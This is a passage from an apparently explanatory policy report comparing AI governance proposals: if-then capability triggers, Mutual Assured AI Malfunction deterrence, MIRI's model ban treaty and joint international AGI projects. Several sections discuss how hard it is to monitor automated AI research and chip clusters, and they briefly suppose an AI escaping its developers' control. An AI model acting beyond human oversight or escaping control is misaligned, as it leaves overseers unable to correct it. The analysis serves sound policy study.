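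Westover also doubts that auditors could enforce a trigger fairly. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous development might then continue with official approval. Westover also mentions that a pause could last too long because the auditors are never satisfied.

Supporters of triggers can answer some of this by building the means to halt in advance, as proposed in the July letter, and by using a larger buffer. But the buffer has to be at least as large as the uncertainty about the danger threshold. If developers can estimate when they will reach the threshold to within a few months, they can safely keep working until they are fairly close to it. If their estimate could be wrong by several years, a large enough buffer might require them to stop today, as MIRI's ban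 would. Much of the dispute is about how well tests can reduce that uncertainty.

### Would a military stop?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, object to triggers for a different reason. Militaries want the capabilities on the usual lists, such as hacking and operating without human help. A test result that is supposed to make both the United States and China stop could instead show each of them that a valuable weapon is within reach.

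This problem is serious for thresholds based on hacking or autonomy, but less so for Karnofsky's main example, because no government gains from letting novices make biological weapons. Armed forces might also gladly accept some of the required safeguards, since they would want to keep the weights of a powerful hacking model secret. They would object only to the duty to stop.

The American restrictions of 2026 fit this pattern. According to Fortune, officials responded to worrying capabilities by controlling who could use the models. A government can restrict other people's access to a capability in this way while keeping it for itself.

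The objection also applies to MIRI's ban, since a general who wants a hacking model today will probably want a better one that does not exist yet. But the ban has the advantage of starting before either side has that better model to give up. Unlike a company's voluntary commitment, it would also be backed by inspectors and the threat of force.

### When a model becomes dangerous after release

A model can pass its tests and gain the dangerous skill later. For example, a developer might estimate before release that a novice with the model's help would have a 4% chance of making a catastrophic weapon. If the threshold is 10% and the buffer requires extra safeguards from 5%, the developer may release the model with ordinary safeguards. Six months later, the chance could be 12% because users have found better prompts and connected the model to laboratory software, even though its weights haven't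 changed.

Karnofsky anticipated this problem. He wants skilled testers to try hard to get the best performance out of a model, because it may show a new skill when people prompt it differently, train it further or give it more tools. He also admits that tests will probably never completely rule out a dangerous capability. In this case the testers did not try hard enough, and the buffer was too small.

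A trigger can still help if the model runs only on the developer's own computers. The developer can test the model again every month. People are in danger from the time a dangerous skill appears until someone notices it, but the developer can then strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can do almost nothing, because every downloaded copy has the skill too. A sensible commitment would therefore set a much lower threshold for publishing a model than for offering it as an online service.

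MIRI's ban would do better if training the model took more than 10²⁴ FLOP, because nobody could legally have built it. It would do less about existing models. People could keep running them and improve their results with better prompts and tools, which the limits on training would not cover. A small group with 16 uninspected chips could make the same discovery with a model downloaded before the ban. Neither approach would prevent this, but the ban would keep the risk from growing each year as stronger models are built.

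Discovering a skill late is a bigger problem for triggers if the skill is AI research. Suppose the developer learns after six months that its model, with the right tools, can do most of the work of designing a successor, and that its staff have been using it that way. Withdrawing the model would not erase the methods it had found or the successor it had helped to train. Amodei's waiting period is meant to reduce this danger by giving evaluators time to study a new model before it is used in the research, but even a 90-day wait would have ended about three months before anyone noticed the skill.

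## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a standoff in which any country that makes a bid for superintelligence can expect rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM relies on rival countries to stop a project, whereas an if-then commitment requires a developer to look for danger signs in its own models and stop itself.

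### How MAIM would work

A country has two reasons to fear a rival's superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it might quickly develop weapons that nobody else can match, and perhaps a way around nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, the system could endanger every country, including the rival's allies. Promises of good behavior would not reassure other countries much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

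The main red line in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", or fully automated AI research. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, with very little human oversight of the new systems.

A country that saw a rival doing this would climb an escalation ladder. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists the rungs as covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks, and broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down.

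Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this standoff already exists in a rough form. Spy agencies routinely watch foreign technology projects, the largest AI data centers are hard to hide, and security at most AI companies is lax. A government can threaten such a project without a treaty. The paper therefore concentrates on making the standoff safer. Governments would tell each other which projects alarm them, build data centers far from cities, work toward inspections, and avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that rivals panic. Meanwhile, everyone could keep developing AI below the red line.

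The paper rejects two alternatives. It calls a moratorium "toothless" without verification, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and predicts that countries would break a treaty not backed by a threat of force. It argues that a national project to reach superintelligence first and keep a monopoly on it would be impossible to hide and would provoke hostile measures from rivals. The criticism of moratoria fits the 2023 pause letter well but fits MIRI's model agreement poorly, because that agreement includes both inspections and force.

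In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the paper's forecast that threats of sabotage will keep any country from building superintelligence alone from its advice to governments on making those threats work better. The forecast could be right and the advice wrong, for instance if countries attack each other's data centers and a war follows.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

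David Abecassis wrote *Refining MAIM* in April 2025, seven months before he and his MIRI colleagues published the model agreement. He drew partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, who studies military deterrence at the American research organization RAND, and arrived at seven conditions:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Other countries can monitor the red line.
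3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They have a credible ability to carry out their threat.
5. They have a credible will to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost is greater than the gain from crossing the line.
7. The leaders they want to deter respond to costs and benefits.

Abecassis illustrates deterrence with Taiwan. The United States wants to deter China from a large-scale attack on the island, so it threatens, somewhat vaguely, to intervene and inflict severe economic damage. The red line is the start of the attack. China cannot conquer Taiwan by force without crossing it, and an invasion fleet would be easy to distinguish from normal shipping.

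### Can rivals see the red line?

Abecassis considers red lines MAIM's main weakness. A country probably can't race to superintelligence without automating AI research, so a red line against doing so would be hard to avoid crossing, but it comes very late. Other governments would have to notice and act before the new systems gave their owner a decisive advantage.

The line is also unclear, because AI takes over research gradually. If a company automated 60% of its research one year and 70% the next, its rivals would never see one obvious moment to act. Deterrence theorists call advancing in small steps like this salami slicing. Drawing the line earlier, at models that could automate research, has the same problem as an if-then commitment, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

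METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard the monitoring would be. Even with the company's cooperation, METR could not determine how much faster Anthropic was progressing. A foreign spy agency would have to make a similar judgment from outside, and its government might then have to decide whether to attack.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), worries that governments would watch chips and data centers, which are fairly visible, and miss new algorithms. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms. Monitoring is also harder because American research is spread over at least a dozen laboratories. Governments have good reasons to hide their progress or lie about it. Spies sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal the methods needed to catch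 up.

A government could therefore miss a real bid for superintelligence, or attack a project that posed no threat. In Arnold's hypothetical example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and American officials mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for superintelligence in any given year, and a spy agency detects 90% of real bids but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. The chance that a given alarm is real is then 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%. A government that acted on every alarm would attack an ordinary project about two times out of three.

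Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't make a convincing threat if it can't tell when a rival has crossed the line, and it can't tell that until it has used threats to get inspections. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival opened its laboratories, but countries tend to resist blackmail.

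### Would a rival believe the threat?

A government that knew a rival had crossed the line might still be unable to stop it. Abecassis expects sabotage mostly to delay a rival, since developers can return to an earlier version of a model and no single attack is likely to reach all their hardware. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Abecassis has watched tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, only more slowly.

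A few exercises are weak evidence, and Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with the conclusion. They argue that leading AI projects depend on huge, costly facilities and on a chip supply chain that powerful countries could block for months or years. They say that protecting both would take so much time and money that a developer would fall behind.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, also doubted that the threat was credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might be feasible, but it would leave much of the rival's AI industry working.

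States' willingness to attack is equally doubtful. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States suggested in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who took this seriously might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Abecassis discusses willingness only briefly, but thinks the escalation ladder could help, because a government that climbs it step by step shows that it is serious.

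Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They list seven features that made MAD work, including a clear red line, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these features don't matter for MAIM, because its threat is to stop a project in advance rather than to retaliate. The prospect of losing its project could deter a country even if it would never find out who was responsible. This is a fair answer about retaliation and identifying the attacker, but MAIM still needs a red line that others can see.

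### Would sabotage cost enough?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a country loses its superintelligence program whether it gives the program up or goes ahead and has it sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the threat of sabotage gives the country little reason not to try.

A rough calculation shows how reliable sabotage must be to deter leaders, given what they lose by failing. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops the project, *G* the value that leaders place on success, and *L* the extra loss they suffer if they try and fail. They have a reason to try whenever (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If *G* is 100 and *L* is 10, sabotage has to work more than about 91% of the time to deter them. If *L* is zero, because they lose only the program they would have given up anyway, sabotage has to be certain to work. If *L* is 100, the requirement falls to 50%.

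The easiest way to strengthen the deterrent is to threaten something besides the AI project. Abecassis describes this as a move from deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, to deterrence by punishment, which makes a country worse off even if it succeeds. Punishment is more likely to lead to war, so making MAIM strong enough to deter could turn a fairly safe policy into a much more dangerous one.

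Many leaders would hesitate to risk losing an enormous investment or starting a war, even if the odds favored a bid for superintelligence, and Abecassis counts this in MAIM's favor. But leaders who expect a rival to dominate them forever may accept risks they would normally refuse. They may also be reluctant to restrain private companies that seem to offer their best chance of winning.

In their RAND critique, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argue that threats might speed up the race. A country that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it may be able to prevent any attack, so a country that fears sabotage has a reason to hurry. Its rivals know this, so they have a reason to attack early. The three feared that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

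### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025. They think many of the complaints are about the race to superintelligence, because poor intelligence about rivals, sudden breakthroughs and the temptation to attack early would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing from them. They see sabotaging an attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence as self-defense, because whoever makes the attempt is the aggressor.

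MAIM's defenders are right that critics sometimes compare it with a calm world that isn't a realistic option. But governments can respond to the same race in other ways. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other in AI, and protect their infrastructure well enough to survive any attacks that still occur. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise aims to prevent conflict by making the AI industry more resilient while American progress continues.

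Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no country ever gains an overwhelming lead. Resilience makes sense in that case. It offers much less protection if automated AI research lets one developer pull far ahead, which looks more plausible after METR's findings at Anthropic. It also offers little protection if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Its methods would also hinder the other proposals, since hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure makes sabotage and inspection harder.

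Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit. They argue that ongoing talks could make the line clearer, and that small acts of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far. They also say that most forecasts put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months or years, long enough for others to respond.

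The power grid example offers little reassurance. Everyone can tell when a city loses electricity, but a company could automate the last part of its research without outsiders noticing. A country that tests the limits of MAIM also moves closer to superintelligence with every step, while an attacker gains little from testing how much damage to a grid is too much. Ambiguity would probably make governments more cautious, but they still wouldn't know where to stop.

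Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument is that deterrence could lead to cooperation. Suspicious governments won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop cheating. Fear of sabotage might persuade them to open their data centers to inspection, so that rivals don't attack a harmless project by mistake. Inspectors could then enforce more exact limits, including earlier red lines with wider safety margins. MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until countries had something more stable. The argument partly answers Abecassis's charge of circularity, because a government may accept inspections out of fear of a mistaken attack, even if the threat against it is vague. But it would have to fear that attack more than letting foreign inspectors see its most valuable technology.

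They also argue that MAIM can help even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If a country insists on racing, threats may steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. This claim is much weaker than the one in the paper's title, because a slower race may still end in superintelligence.

Delaney put numbers on the whole debate in December 2025, assuming that the United States leads and China is the one threatening sabotage:

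| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of such a delay. The 17-point difference is the chance that China attacks and the United States keeps going, which is probably the most dangerous outcome.

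These are one person's guesses. Even so, they suggest that a government shouldn't count on MAIM to stop superintelligence by itself.

### Two red lines compared

Abecassis ended his essay by calling for earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centers. The model agreement he later helped write has a line of this kind: nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. His seven conditions can be applied to that line and to the one in MAIM:

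| Condition | Fully automated AI research | Unmonitored cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| No way around the line | Probably met, but the line comes late | Met for secret projects, as long as training takes many chips |
| Others can monitor it | Poor, because the evidence is inside a company | Good for thousands of chips, poor for fewer than 100 |
| Clear to communicate | Poor, because automation is gradual | Good, because inspectors can count chips |
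| Ability to act | Doubtful, because copies of the model may exist elsewhere | Better, because export controls make lost chips hard to replace |
| Will to act | Strong motive, but a high risk of war | Strong for a large secret site, weak for a few extra chips |
| Cost exceeds gain | Doubtful, because success looks close | Better, because one hidden cluster gains little at first |
| Leaders respond to costs | Uncertain, with little time to think | Uncertain, with more time to think |

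Suppose an American company has fully automated its research and China finds out a month later. The delay makes China's threat of sabotage less effective. So does Chinese officials' uncertainty about whether the research is fully automated, how close the company is to superintelligence, and whether an attack would achieve anything if the models have been copied. The Americans may also believe they are weeks from winning, which would make them harder to deter.

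Suppose instead that China finds 10,000 unregistered chips in an American warehouse. The violation is plain, and the chips may not have trained anything dangerous yet. China can ask for an inspection and publish its evidence, and there is probably still time to use sanctions before anyone considers force.

The chip limit is also vulnerable to salami slicing, or breaking a limit in small steps, since nobody will start a war over one chip more than the 16 allowed. But the small clusters that inspectors are most likely to miss matter least for now, because they train slowly. 100 hidden H100s would need about 116 days to reach the agreement's upper training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 32 years to reach 10²⁶. A site with 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ in 116 days, but it would be much easier to find.

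This advantage would shrink as algorithms improved, so a red line based on chips would work in the long term only if the restrictions on research worked too.

It also does nothing about a country that cheats openly. A government could expel the inspectors from a registered data center with 100,000 H100s and finish a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this concern but hope that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement will be enough. If they are wrong, the other countries would face much the same crisis as under MAIM, with less than two weeks to respond.

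On balance, the chip line is the better red line for deterrence, but it is also much more restrictive. MAIM's line leaves companies free to develop more capable AI until they are close to automating research, while the chip line makes sense only alongside limits on what people may do with the chips they declare. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off, or that alignment is likely to succeed, may reasonably accept a worse red line in exchange for fewer restrictions.

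### Where MAIM and MIRI's ban meet

MIRI also accepts the use of force. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for countries to be willing to destroy rogue data centers, and Article XII of the model agreement permits attacks on a superintelligence project as a last resort. Like MAIM, the agreement puts milder measures before violent ones. Both sides of the debate cite the American use of force against Iran's nuclear program as a precedent. The comparison is limited because the United States and China, unlike Iran, could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

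MIRI presents enforcement as self-defense by a coalition. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI imagines leaders in the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom who believe their survival depends on nobody building superintelligence, and who announce that they will treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to challenge them.

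Under MAIM, China and the United States mainly fear each other, and each has to be ready to attack a nuclear-armed rival. MIRI's coalition would direct most of its threats at smaller countries that did not share its members' main fear, which is of the AI itself. This makes the coalition's threats more believable, at least until one of its leading members cheats.

MIRI's version also changes the incentives, since a leader who was sure that superintelligence would kill everyone would hardly need deterring. MIRI concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try to build it. Many governments that worry about AI today are probably closer to the second leader. A coalition of such governments would have to deter its own members as well as outsiders, and would face most of the problems that Abecassis found in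 MAIM.

The remaining differences show up in the answers to the five questions:

| | MAIM | MIRI's model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt? | A country sees a rival's project as an imminent threat | Countries adopt the agreement |
| What does it cover? | Bids for superintelligence, especially fully automated AI research | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, large unmonitored clusters, some research |
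| What ends it? | Not stated; the rival may back down or the two sides may agree on terms | No end date; the US and China must agree |
| What enforces it? | The threat of sabotage, with inspections if countries accept them | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |
| What may people keep building? | Anything that no rival considers worth attacking | Small models, approved medium-sized ones, narrow applications |

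Threats of sabotage are less dangerous if a treaty comes first. Under MIRI's agreement, countries would know the limits in advance, so an attack would at least have an agreed reason. In the simplest form of MAIM, a sabotaged country might not know which limit it had broken and could mistake the sabotage for the start of a wider war.

MAIM can begin now because American and Chinese leaders already distrust each other, whereas few of them share MIRI's belief that superintelligence would kill its builder. Hendrycks and Khoja want to use that distrust to obtain inspections and then tighter limits. Plan A also uses deterrence in its negotiated slowdown. MIRI wants governments to agree on the danger and the limits before backing the limits with force. Forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so both MAIM and MIRI's treaty may be too slow. An AI project could cross MAIM's red line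 before inspections are in place to detect it, and MIRI's treaty has not reached the first of its six stages.

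## A single international project to build advanced AI

Under MAIM, rival AI projects continue, and each government is prepared to sabotage the others' projects. A joint project would replace these rival projects with one run by several countries. Its supporters hope that a laboratory without close competitors could spend more time on safety.

People use similar names for quite different plans. In a "CERN for AI", countries and companies would pool their research, much as the member countries of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, share instruments too expensive for most of them to build alone. Anyone who stayed out could carry on building AI. An exclusive project adds a worldwide ban on anyone else doing this work. A national project, or "Manhattan Project for AI", also gathers the work in one place, but under a single government that hopes to keep a monopoly on the result.

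A national project has had some support in Washington. In 2024, a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that year that a healthy American lead would help safety, because the United States could give up part of it to work on alignment when the danger grew. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might go to war before the Americans got that far, and that a monopoly could also serve a dictator in Washington. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the government being willing to give up some of its lead, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

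### Brundage's CERN for AI

One of the more detailed plans for pooled research comes from Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a blog post of December 2024. Brundage had recently left OpenAI. In this plan, a growing coalition of companies and countries would take four steps, with some overlap between them:

1. They develop secure chips and data centers, and raise the protection of model weights to the highest of five levels on a scale from RAND.
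2. They speed up safety research, partly by attacking one another's models to find flaws. They also agree on how much risk to accept before each advance, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.
3. They pool computing power, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human level, with tests along the way.
4. They share the results with the world.

Security comes first because thieves could otherwise take whatever the partners had just built together.

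Brundage would like the United States to lead from the start. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would join early because they already share intelligence with the United States. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also join early because chipmaking depends on them. China could join once the security work had gone well, though Brundage warns against putting off that question for long. Companies could join in small steps. One might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%, so that no company has to take a large risk all at once.

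Brundage wants to keep the most capable AI in one place but spread out control over it. Governments and the public would help set the rules for how the AI behaves, and riskier decisions would need more people's approval. Randomly chosen citizens might make some of these decisions, because a country with a secret AI project could otherwise use its vote to slow the joint project while it caught up.

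The project would use its best AI directly on problems such as disease, and give people around the world limited remote access to it. Weaker versions could run in secure data centers elsewhere, and the project might publish the weights of some of them. Brundage leaves open how companies would make money from the project and whether it should include military work.

Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, had already found problems with pooled projects. General-purpose AI can also be used for harm, which makes it hard to distribute widely. They also thought that a joint safety project might struggle to get access to companies' models and might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories that need them. The objection about access still applies to Brundage's second step, which depends on companies opening their models to competitors.

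A larger weakness is that companies would keep advancing AI during the first two steps, and the plan has no general ban on outsiders. If safety research fell behind, the project could slow down only for as long as its lead over outsiders allowed. Brundage concedes this and doesn't consider the plan sufficient by itself. A surgical pause has the same limit, although a project with most of the world's computing power and talent would probably have a much bigger lead.

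### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, remove that limit by making MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest capping all other training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the same figure that MIRI's drafters chose two years later. Cloud computing companies, which already track large jobs for routine purposes such as billing, would block anything bigger. To make the ban last, members would also track AI chips and restrict exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

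Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China championing the project, with membership open to every country. All members would enforce the ban, but only a few vetted researchers would work on the most advanced systems. The proposal does not specify how members would vote, which is a serious gap because the project would be the world's only builder of AGI.

Under the security rules, the computers would have no internet connection, researchers would see only their own part of the work, and security staff would monitor their private lives. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and nobody who left could take a similar job elsewhere. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that so much centralization might slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

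MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for provably safe designs that can do the same things. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable systems, stopping to wait for a breakthrough whenever it couldn't prove one safe. The first benefits would come from narrow scientific AI like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. More general systems would follow, and members would share the profits.

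Even this cautious research could be dangerous, because MAGIC might find a way to get the same capability from a smaller model. If that method leaked, somebody could apply it to a large model and make it much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose checking results before sharing them, even with member countries.

Advocates of an international monopoly often cite the Baruch Plan of 1946. Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, proposed that a United Nations authority own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect the rest. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the plan failed. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles. Brundage thinks it is too early to say, because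 AI began in private companies and not in a military program. Advanced chips also depend on a very complex machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons fairly cheaply. This dependence on one supplier helps with enforcement, but it does little to settle who must give something up first, the dispute that caused the Baruch Plan to fail.

### An Intelsat for AGI

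More recent designs start with a smaller group of countries and give the United States more control. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, takes Intelsat as its model, the organization that set up the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States could have built the network alone but chose to involve its allies, largely to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

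The negotiators finished an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed a law calling for the network. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. Intelsat's satellites reached every continent by 1969. The permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

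Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty, which it presents as tentative. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Countries could vote in proportion to their shares:

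| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies, which could not vote | 23% |

The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, and the other countries could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. If every other founder voted with it, the United States would have at least 67% of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision.

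Several safeguards are meant to stop the United States from seizing the AGI once it exists. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would have to work against the United States even though it would host the other half of the computing power.

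Members would agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. That is a thousand times MIRI's limit, and a company with 100,000 H100s would need about 116 days to reach it. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get cheap access to the project's AI, part of its profits and its promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that didn't respect the limit would lose all trade related to AI.

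The project would also train models three to ten times larger than anyone would have built otherwise. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough to let developers stop when they need to. It thinks even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* adds that such a project should hold back the riskiest capabilities and speed up helpful ones. MIRI thinks alignment may take decades, so it would see reaching AGI earlier to gain a few months as a bad trade.

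Like Intelsat's, the draft treaty is an interim one, which countries would replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But all sides in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up influence that it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make that bargain if its lead in AI is growing. Forethought also argues, in another paper in the series, that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. If it did, one country could hold 52% of the votes in that government for as long as five years.

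In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) also prefers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks a purely corporate project would lack legitimacy and a purely national one would frighten other countries.

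Starting with allies should make negotiations quicker, as it did for Intelsat. But until China joins, the project's members are still racing China. China might also see little difference between an American monopoly and one in which the United States holds 52% of the votes.

The three main designs answer the five questions as follows:

| | Brundage's plan | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
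| What starts the halt? | No general halt | Countries adopt the ban | Countries adopt the treaty |
| What does it cover? | Only the project's own work, if safety falls behind | All other training above 10²⁴ FLOP | All other training above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval |
| What ends it? | The project meets its agreed safety standard | Not stated for outsiders | The project can change the limit, and a new treaty must follow |
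| What enforces it? | The members' own agreement | Cloud companies, chip tracking, export controls | Loss of AI trade and other benefits |
| What may people keep building? | Anything, inside or outside the project | Smaller and narrow models; the project may go further if it can prove safety | Models below the limit; the project goes on to superintelligence |

### Can pooling supply the missing knowledge?

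MIRI answers these plans in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, part of the online notes to its book. Its main argument is that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and cooperation doesn't change that. MIRI compares a joint project to a group of alchemists, who couldn't turn lead into gold even if they all agreed on the best plan.

The argument works against the view that a superintelligence would be safe because many countries built it together. Brundage makes a more modest claim. The best security engineer and the best safety researcher may work for different companies, neither of which may have the most advanced model, and a joint project could bring them together and give them more time. That would help if alignment mostly needs more of the kind of research people already know how to do, but much less if the field lacks some basic idea, as alchemy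 did.

Physicists at the real CERN reported in 2025 that they had turned lead into gold, in amounts far too small to see. They used a science that no alchemist had, and no alchemist could have predicted when it would arrive. Supporters of joint research can take some comfort from this, but it is a poor basis for estimating how long their research will take.

A joint project would be dangerous if it built advanced AI without knowing how to make it safe. Lacking that knowledge wouldn't be dangerous by itself, because the project could choose not to build. Under MAGIC's rules, researchers who couldn't prove a system safe would stop.

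### Could the project keep refusing?

MIRI expects that a single international project would end up building superintelligence. The head of the laboratory might think approving research was part of the job, or find it awkward to keep disappointing brilliant people who promised a cure for cancer. *If Anyone Builds It* says this person would have to refuse thousands of proposals without exception, probably for decades.

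Even rare mistakes by officials could let a dangerous proposal through. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 dangerous proposals over the life of the project, and officials have a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly approving each one. The chance that they approve at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the error rate is a tenth of that, the chance is still almost 10%. These figures assume that each decision is independent and each mistake is fatal, although later tests might catch some mistakes.

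MIRI concludes from two disasters in 1986 that people seem to accept at most three delays, and that officials facing a fourth failed AI safety test would probably go ahead. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays in quick succession, and the crew died. Three months later, a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant ended in the meltdown. The operators had already attempted the test in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and when the 1986 test ran late, they expected to lose their jobs if they failed to carry it out.

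This is weak evidence for a general rule. MIRI picked two cases that ended badly and did not count the times officials postponed something until it was safe. It also admits to knowing less about institutions than about AI. Still, people at an organization that exists to launch shuttles have reasons to launch them, and the designs for a joint project would create similar incentives. MAGIC's members would join partly for medical breakthroughs and a share of the profits. In Forethought's version, the countries that vote on whether to deploy a model are also shareholders, so voting no would delay their returns.

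AI companies already face these pressures, and they also compete with one another. The argument is therefore a weak reason to prefer the current race to a joint project, and a better reason to prefer a ban to either.

### Would the same pressure end MIRI's ban too early?

MIRI's ban would also depend on officials continuing to resist pressure to loosen it. Companies would ask for higher training limits, patients would ask for the cures that more capable AI might bring, and a government with many idle chips would want to use them. If the ban lasted thirty years, the United States alone would hold seven or eight presidential elections, and any winner might be less worried about superintelligence than the president who signed the ban.

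The ban has some advantages over a joint project. The double veto lets a single nervous government keep the training limits low. The officials who run the ban would have no half-finished superintelligence to complete, and their careers wouldn't depend on building one. Mistakes would also be easier to correct. If the officials raised the training limit slightly too far, they could lower it again, provided nobody had yet built anything catastrophic.

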